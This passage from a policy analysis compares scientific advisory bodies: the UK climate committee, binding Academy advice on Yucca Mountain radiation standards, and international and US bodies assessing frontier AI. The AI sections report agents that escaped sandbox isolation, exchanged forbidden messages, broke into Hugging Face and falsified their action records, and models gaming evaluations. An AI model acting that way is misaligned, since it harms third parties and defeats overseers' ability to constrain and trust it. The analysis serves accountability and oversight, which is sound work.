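Ministers set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended, but they have been much slower to adopt policies that would meet them. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the emissions cuts needed to reach the country's 2030 target. Ministers face little opposition when they accept a distant cap, but new rules on heating or farming provoke it at once, and a duty to reply cannot change that.

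Courts also play a part in the British system. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government had given Parliament too little detail on how its policies would meet the sixth carbon budget, and in 2024 it found the replacement plan unlawful too. Both cases concerned the government's duties to prepare policies and report on them, not a failure to answer the committee.

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) measured the committee's influence in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* by studying how members of Parliament referred to it. They found that politicians of different parties treated it as a trusted source of information and often cited it when pressing for more ambitious policy. This is good evidence that the committee's analysis reached the people who hold ministers to account, but weaker evidence that it influenced decisions. Politicians who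 already want stronger policy have good reason to quote a respected body that agrees with them, which Weiss would have called political use.

The cross-party agreement the committee relied on has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the 2008 Act if her party won the next election, arguing that its targets had made energy more expensive and held back growth. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister whose government adopted the net-zero target in 2019, condemned the plan. Reform UK has also promised to abandon net zero. Both parties were in opposition, and the next general election is not due until 2029.

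Repealing the Act would end the committee's legal role, which no American administration has tried to do to the air committee, but it would need a vote in Parliament. Without repeal, British ministers would find it difficult to copy EPA's dismissals, because the UK government appoints the committee jointly with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Act allows them to remove a member only on grounds such as prolonged absence or unfitness for the post.

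## Nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain: academy advice made binding

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 is one of the few laws that bind an agency to an academy's advice. In section 801, Congress directed EPA to set radiation standards for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and required them to be "based upon and consistent with" the National Academy of Sciences' findings and recommendations. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, EPA can depart from its advisers' advice if it explains why.

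Yucca Mountain is in the desert about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for burying the country's spent reactor fuel and divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Energy would choose, build and run a repository, the EPA would set the safety standards, and the NRC would decide whether to license it. In 1987 Congress dropped every candidate site except Yucca Mountain. The department planned to put 70,000 metric tons of waste in tunnels about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table.

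EPA already had a general standard for repositories, which applied for 10,000 years after burial. Section 801 exempted Yucca Mountain from it and required EPA to commission a study from the Academy before writing a new one. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote in a commentary that they wanted expert guidance from the Academy rather than specific standards, and that they did not intend to limit EPA's discretion over public health. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, and a court later had to decide how much discretion EPA had left.

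### The Academy's 1995 report

The Academy's committee followed its usual study process and published *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* in August 1995. According to the National Academies, the canisters would eventually corrode, and water seeping through the rock could then carry radioactive material down to the aquifer and on to wells used for drinking and irrigation. This might take tens to hundreds of thousands of years, by which time most of the radioactive material would have decayed.

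Some of it would not. If half the atoms of a substance decay in *T* years (its half-life), the share left after *t* years is:

(1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so practically none is left after 10,000 years. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of 2.2 million years, so 99.7% of it remains after 10,000 years and 91% after 300,000 years. In projections that EPA reviewed, neptunium-237 and plutonium-242 were the dominant substances from about 300,000 years to one million years.

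The committee therefore recommended that regulators judge the repository at the time of peak risk, whenever that came, as long as the geology remained stable, which it expected to be about a million years. It thought scientists could assess most of the physical and geological processes over that period, and that some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. It found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It also objected that a design could meet the shorter standard rather easily, just by delaying leaks until after the deadline.

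The committee was much less confident about predicting how people would live. It thought nobody could do so more than a few hundred years ahead, so regulators would have to make assumptions about where future people would settle and what they would eat and drink.

The committee left the most obvious value judgement to others by not recommending a level of acceptable risk, writing that the specific level "cannot be identified by scientific analysis." It also took no position on whether Yucca Mountain was a suitable site or whether the country needed a repository soon. It was less clear about the time period. It recommended using peak risk, but added that the choice of period had policy aspects it had not addressed. EPA might, for example, want to treat radioactive waste and other long-lived hazardous waste consistently. Peterson, Kastenberg and Corradini quote another passage, in which the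 committee described fairness between generations as an ethical issue that could affect the standard.

### Why the 10,000-year cut-off mattered

In June 2001 EPA kept the 10,000-year period. It set a limit of 15 millirem a year on the radiation dose to a person living near the site who drinks local well water and eats locally grown food. Natural sources give the average American about 300 millirem a year. The Department of Energy also had to calculate the highest dose after 10,000 years and publish it in an environmental impact statement, but no limit applied to that dose.

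EPA acknowledged that it was not following the Academy's recommendation and gave its reasons, which the D.C. Circuit set out in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). EPA used a 10,000-year period for other long-lived hazardous waste and in its general repository standard, as did many programmes abroad. It said that no country had ever regulated radiation up to the time of peak dose, that a shorter period would focus attention on features engineers could control, and that projections of human exposure over much longer periods were very uncertain. The Department of Energy had supported EPA, calling a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

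These are serious reasons, and they might have been enough if EPA had only been required to explain its decision. But the cut-off could decide whether a repository passed. The table below uses invented doses for a repository whose canisters hold for thousands of years and then slowly fail. The last column gives the limits that EPA adopted in 2008.

| Years after burial | Projected dose (millirem a year) | 2001 limit | Limit if 15 applied throughout | 2008 limit |
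|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 20 | None | 15 | 100 |
| 400,000 | 60 | None | 15 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | None | 15 | 100 |

This repository easily passes the 2001 rule, because the highest dose that counts is 1 millirem. It would fail if the 15-millirem limit applied for the whole million years, because its peak dose is four times that limit. It passes under the 2008 limits, but would fail if its peak dose rose above 100 millirem.

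### The 2004 ruling

Nevada and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the standard was too weak. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also sued, objecting to a separate limit that EPA had set for groundwater.

The court used a two-step test that applied at the time to disputes over an agency's reading of a law. The judges first asked whether Congress had settled the question clearly, and decided that it had not. Earlier cases had held that "consistent with" requires compatibility rather than an exact match. They then asked whether EPA's reading was reasonable, which was an easier test for the agency to meet. (The Supreme Court abolished this deference in 2024, so judges would now decide for themselves what such a phrase means.)

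EPA still lost. The judges wrote that its position would make sense "only in a world where 'based upon' means 'in disregard of'". EPA argued that Congress had endorsed 10,000 years by mentioning that figure in the Act. The judges replied that the figure appeared only in a question to the Academy about people breaking into the repository, and that a separate provision governed how EPA set its standards. EPA also relied on the Academy's remark about policy aspects. The judges called this "far too thin a reed", because the same committee had expressly rejected the period EPA chose. The rule required the Department of Energy to calculate later doses, but this did not help EPA, because no dose, however high, would have broken the rule.

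The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule's 10,000-year cutoff. EPA could either write a standard consistent with the Academy's findings or ask Congress for permission to depart from them. The judges did not require EPA to copy the report. They wrote that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from peak dose and then adjusted the period for policy reasons the Academy had not considered.

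The industry's challenge showed another limit on the Academy's power. The 1995 report made no recommendation for or against a separate groundwater limit, so EPA was free to add one. The Academy had sharply criticised the idea in a 1999 letter, but the court held that the Act made only the formal study's findings binding.

### The standard of 2008

EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to one million years. The NRC wrote the new limits into its licensing rules in March 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, no federal agency had ever tried to protect public health so far into the future.

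The effect of advice is easier to trace here than in the air pollution cases, where new evidence and a new administration also affected the result. EPA had read the Academy's recommendation and rejected it in 2001. It extended the standard only after a court ruled that the Act required it to.

The Academy had less influence over how strict the new limit was than over the period it covered. The rule allows people living after year 10,000 to receive almost seven times the dose allowed before then. The campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap's *New Yucca Rule Would Allow Equivalent of 1700 Chest Xrays* (2008) estimated that this later limit, 100 millirem a year, would cause one cancer for every 125 people exposed, and pointed out that EPA had long regarded that dose as too high to protect health. Section 801 gave critics little help in challenging the limit, because the Academy had declined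 to say what level of risk was acceptable and so left the choice to EPA.

### Why the repository was never built

In 2002, while the lawsuits were under way, Congress approved the site over Nevada's formal objection. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, and the NRC accepted the application for review. In January 2010 the Obama administration decided to withdraw the application permanently, according to the *Brief of Petitioners* (2011) in a case challenging the decision. Obama had campaigned against the project, as had Harry Reid of Nevada, the Senate majority leader. Congress then stopped funding the project.

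Neither the Academy's advice nor the stricter standard caused this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had cited no technical or safety problem when it ended the programme, according to OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to continue its review with its remaining money, and the NRC staff completed their safety evaluation in 2015. They concluded that the design would meet the long-term limits, but advised against authorising construction because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. Their review shows that regulators could apply a million-year standard, which the department had doubted in 1999, though it does not prove that projections over that period are reliable.

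Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the only site for the repository. Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* reported in October 2026 that the licensing proceeding was suspended and the project had no opening date. The country has more than 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and other radioactive waste. In July 2026 five states signed non-binding agreements to consider hosting "campuses" that would combine waste sites with other nuclear industry, according to the Associated Press' *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (2026). On 1 December the Department of Energy announced that it was drafting agreements with three of them, Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) reported that talks with Idaho were continuing.

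None of these states can take the waste for permanent disposal until Congress changes the law. A department spokesperson told a Nevada newspaper that the clause reserving permanent disposal for Yucca Mountain would probably have to be repealed. Nevada's two senators have reintroduced a bill to repeal the clause and end the licensing proceeding, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*.

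The Academy's advice would also not be binding at a new site, because section 801 covers only Yucca Mountain. Unless Congress or EPA decided otherwise, EPA's general standard would presumably apply, including the 10,000-year period that the Academy criticised.

### Value judgements and unelected scientists

One objection to binding advice is that it weakens democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who appoints a bad EPA administrator, but the Academy's members elect one another. If a law requires the administrator to follow the Academy's advice, people who don't answer to voters may end up making choices about values as well as facts.

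The Academy's committee wrote that it had "no particular authority or expertise" to say what risk society should accept. It tried to identify the questions that science could not settle and policymakers had to decide, and it offered existing standards in the United States and abroad as starting points instead of choosing a limit. This restraint worked for the dose limit, which EPA then set itself.

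It worked less well for the time period. The committee's finding that scientists could assess the geology for a million years was scientific. Deciding whether the government should regulate for that long also requires a judgement about how much weight to give people who will live hundreds of thousands of years from now, compared with the cost of protecting them. *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a sensible policy must compare nuclear waste with other hazardous waste and with the effects of other energy sources. The committee had deliberately left such comparisons aside. Yet its recommendation bound EPA as firmly as its findings did, because Congress had written "findings and recommendations" into the Act.

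Elected legislators chose this arrangement, which weakens the objection. They limited it to one site and one subject, and Congress, unlike the EPA administrator, could still overrule the Academy by passing another law, as the court reminded EPA. In practice, however, reversing a law is hard, and Congress had accepted the Academy's recommendations before anyone knew what they would be.

Binding a government to a committee's advice also gives legal force to the majority's view when experts disagree. One member, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, dissented from parts of the 1995 report and called its methods for estimating exposure flawed and unscientific, according to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain* (1995). An official who is free to weigh advice can take such a dissent into account. Section 801 referred only to the Academy's findings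 and recommendations, and provided no procedure for revising them if later research supported the dissenter.

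## International scientific reports on AI: assessment without legal force

The two international bodies that assess frontier AI are the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report is a regular review of the evidence by a team of researchers with British government support. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members. No government has to consult or answer either body, and neither can compel an AI company to hand over information. By contrast, Congress required EPA to follow the National Academy of Sciences' advice on Yucca Mountain.

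### The International AI Safety Report

The report began at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of what advanced AI could do and how dangerous it was. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind current AI, has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The team issued two shorter updates that autumn, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition the following February.

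More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior scientists, campaign groups, companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the text, and they made no policy recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

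The 2026 edition sorts the risks into three groups. The first is malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The second group is malfunctions, from false information to loss of control. The third is broader social effects, for which the evidence was more limited. The edition found no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

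The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that testing had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. The report described policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

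The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It covered evidence only through November 2025, and within eight months of that cutoff OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers.

### The UN panel and the American vote

In September 2024 a group of UN advisers proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The General Assembly created one on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which also set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance to receive the panel's reports. According to Minkara (2026), its members come from universities, companies, governments, civil society and international organisations, and their three-year terms began on 12 February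 2026. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The previous September, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel has no such control, since its mandate covers only non-military AI and bars it from prescribing policy. The American objection makes more sense as a worry that a shared scientific assessment could become the basis for shared rules. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel in a personal capacity.

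The US government has also stepped back from the Safety Report. It nominated an expert for the 2025 edition but does not appear on the published list of nominating countries for 2026, which includes China but is not exhaustive. US support matters more than most countries' because of its share of AI computing power. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

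The panel published that report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. It covers seven subjects, including security, health, jobs, human rights and child safety. The United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. The panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already disobeyed them. When the panel wrote this, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging forbidden messages for seven weeks, but OpenAI had not told the public.

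### How the climate panel works

According to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), the UN panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate change. The two are alike mostly in purpose. The IPCC's scientists write long assessments. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence stays in only if no government objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot keep a sentence over a government's objection.

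| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 |
| Governments' part in choosing experts | They nominate most authors and elect the bureau that selects them | They nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts | They vote on the members |
| Who settles the text | Governments, for the summary | The writers and the chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
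| Usual pace | A full assessment every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on new events |

Government approval is slow and can remove awkward material. In 2014 delegates struck figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions, although they stayed in the full report. But approval also commits governments to the findings in a way that neither AI body can obtain. A government that has accepted every sentence of a summary will find it hard to dispute the science when it negotiates a treaty the following year.

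The AI bodies gave up that commitment for speed and freedom from government editing. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 Safety Report, but the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The UN panel's findings are also not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Any government can therefore say it never agreed to the findings.

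The panel also defines consensus more loosely than the US National Academies, whose committee members either accept every finding or publish a dissent. UN panel members affirm broad agreement but need not each endorse every point. This lets the 40 members publish quickly, but readers cannot tell which findings had only narrow support.

The two AI bodies are also not independent of each other. Bengio leads one and helps lead the other, and two senior advisers to the Safety Report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN panel. Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma". A government should therefore not treat agreement between them as two separate confirmations.

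### The break-in at Hugging Face

The UN panel's first brief on a specific event covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs in May. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, many without internet access, and intended most agents to work separately. But the agents could fetch software from a shared internal server. On 12 May one agent left a note on that server asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used the same server to reach the internet.

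An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the agents' messages or grasp their significance. Security staff closed one route of attack and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages, and OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report as a record of signs OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

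The evaluation behind the attack was ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. By 8 July, stuck agents had built a new message board on the repaired server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

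On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next few days agents combined them with previously unreported software flaws, ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its agents to the break-in, and it disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

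The intrusion was wide, but the known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but that it had found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather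 information for the rest.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading program worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first described the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the grader would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

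The agents' written reasoning shows that ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Agents also studied ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators assessed contained small falsifications.

OpenAI's review found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training rewarded some of the cheating. The company concluded only that this may have contributed to the behaviour. The case was also unusual, because OpenAI had set the agent to hack software, given it an impossible task and removed some safeguards, so the rate of such behaviour here is not a measure of the rate in ordinary use.

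The investigation had limits that a government inquiry would not have accepted. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the May training runs and the later attack on its own cluster. The researchers spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They stated that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also praised the company's openness. It had invited them back twice to see more data.

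They also had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but said they were "not confident we would have detected it" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

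Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. The commission on Three Mile Island did not have this worry because it could subpoena witnesses.

### The September brief

The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, less than four weeks after the investigators reported. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research, so its brief has the same gaps as those sources. The panel could put the incident in context but had no way to find out what happened in May.

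The UN panel concluded that three conditions long feared by researchers had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's list of what failed: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

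The panel was more troubled by how training can produce such goals. Improving a system's skill can fix failures caused by a lack of it, but can make matters worse if the system is pursuing the wrong goal. The panel also noted that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to predict whether severe loss of control would happen, and gave no probability or date. The panel added that this uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would remain controllable, and that stopping one incident did not show that people could control more capable agents.

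Whether the July incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The Safety Report reserves the term for systems that nobody controls and that people have no clear way to bring back under control. The incident doesn't meet this definition because OpenAI shut its agents down. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident comes much closer to meeting that definition, since OpenAI failed to constrain its agents reliably for about two months. A law triggered by one of these definitions would apply to quite different events from a law triggered by the other.

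The panel offered options drawn from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and made no recommendations. In Pielke's terms this is the work of an honest broker, but the publicity was less restrained. The UN's press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that the panel had called for new safeguards. A government that dislikes the message could fairly ask whether it was reading an assessment or a call for action.

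### Too alarmed, or not alarmed enough

Scientists who disagree about the dangers of AI have worked on the same reports. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually and that people can keep under control. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report and Kapoor was one of its writers. Another senior adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. All three could contribute because the report describes the evidence and the disagreements without settling on one forecast. This makes it hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, but gives officials little help in choosing between the two views.

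Reactions to the July incident were similarly varied. An outside expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went much further than the UN panel. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and said on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it might be the last warning. Her estimate is a personal judgement. The panel's refusal to give a number is easier to defend on the published evidence, but it is less useful to a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention.

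*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of rogue or misaligned agents draws attention away from managers' decisions and may help a company build its legal defence. The paper is about AI companies and the official inquiries in the United States, but its objection is also relevant to the UN brief, which has "misalignment" in its title. The panel did blame poor security, which partly addresses the objection, but it had no evidence about who at OpenAI approved the test conditions, or why.

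### Effects so far

The Safety Report's direct effects on law are hard to find, and its clearest influence has been on researchers. The first Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agreement among scientists on research priorities, presented itself as building on the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Ministers also discuss the report at summits. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records a February session where Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the head of the UK AI Security Institute examined it. The report's ideas also spread through its writers, two of whom in 2026, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, had been lead writers for California's expert group the year before. This influence fits what Weiss called conceptual use.

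The UN panel wrote its preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The meeting could not commit governments to anything, because the founding resolution set it up as a discussion for its co-chairs to summarise, not a treaty negotiation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had told governments "do not wait" when he launched the report, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that the panel's findings will go to the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

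The September brief had a better-placed audience, because world leaders were gathering in New York and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council that week, as Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported. On the day of publication, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human control. They proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Governments normally settle such a text before they announce it, so these had probably agreed on theirs before the brief came out. The incident itself more likely prompted both the brief and the declaration.

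The same is true in the United States. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, cited the incident in arguing that companies should have to report such failures. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Unlike the UN panel, many of these bodies can demand documents.

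## Advice on frontier AI in the United States: federal bodies and California's expert group

The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, but its federal government has its own advisers. The National Academies, a council of presidential advisers and a testing centre in the Commerce Department have all helped advise it on frontier AI. Over the same period California, home to many of the leading developers, received a report from a group of academics at its governor's request. No law required either government to act on the advice. California still passed a law within three months of the report and copied some of the report's sentences into it. The federal administration stopped the testing centre from publishing its results.

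### Three federal sources

| | Legal basis | Access to AI models | Output on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Charter from Congress, 1863 | No right of access | A report on biology (2025) and a short paper on cybersecurity (2026) |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Executive order | No right of access | A report on AI risks, which the White House requested in October 2026 |
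| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | No statute defines its role | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | Assessments of models, unpublished since June 2026 |

*How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) highlights four recent projects, on AI in research, the future of work, biotechnology and cybersecurity. None is mainly about whether developers can control their models, the question behind much of the public alarm in 2026.

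The biotechnology project produced *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a consensus report published in March 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed the Defense Department to commission it. The committee found that AI tools could help design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but could not yet design an entirely new virus, and it recommended that the government keep watching for that ability. President Trump revoked Biden's order after taking office, two months before the report appeared.

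The Academies' work on cybersecurity, *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), was a "rapid expert consultation", a shorter format in which named authors take responsibility for the content. It therefore lacks the authority of a full committee's consensus. A private family fund paid for it, so no federal sponsor was waiting for the results. Its main conclusion, as Galvin (2026) summarises it in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, was that AI would probably favour attackers at first, because it reduces the time and skill an attack takes, and might favour defenders later. Bliss, England and Vigna thought that restricting access to the most advanced models could gain time, but that lasting security would depend on making other systems harder to break into.

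The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology consists mostly of people from outside government. President Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025, and he or a successor could abolish it the same way. Its co-chair is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the president's "AI czar" until earlier in 2026. The council can ask companies for information but cannot compel them to provide it.

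Only the Commerce Department's centre examines the models themselves. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but says neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to them. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, a small fraction of what its British counterpart receives.

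### The testing centre in 2026

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to that company. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

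The ban on publication came within days of Executive Order 14409, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for reviewing new models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days, though they can decline. The White House said it would keep the details of the process secret.

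De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that such a review is reasonable and that officials should keep some of their tests classified. She objects that a developer cannot tell in advance whether the review will cover its model, how long the review might last, or how to contest the result. She compares this with the export rules on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison suggests that the administration could protect dangerous details without withholding everything. A full account of how a model breaks into software might help an attacker, but a statement that the government had tested the model and found it dangerous would reveal much less.

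The centre also had limited influence over a government decision about a particular model. That summer the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of, issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, out of service for nineteen days. The centre appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

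This account relies partly on unnamed sources and does not prove that the centre's findings made no difference. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and test results can influence a decision without anyone citing them. But the centre had no power to start the process, and nobody had to explain how its findings affected the outcome. The Clean Air Act would have required EPA to give such an explanation.

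In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) revealed that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story came from two anonymous former officials. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could raise the centre's standing and perhaps its budget.

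The Anthropic decision supports the more hopeful view to some extent. The centre had test results and a place in the responsible department, but it was far from the people who made the decision. Direct contact with the White House might have helped. The critics have not produced a case in which officials altered a finding, but they would be unlikely to find one, because the centre no longer publishes anything to compare with the official line. To learn of such a case, outsiders would now depend on a disclosure from inside the centre or the White House, like the one that revealed the reactor committee's doubts about the Fermi plant in 1956.

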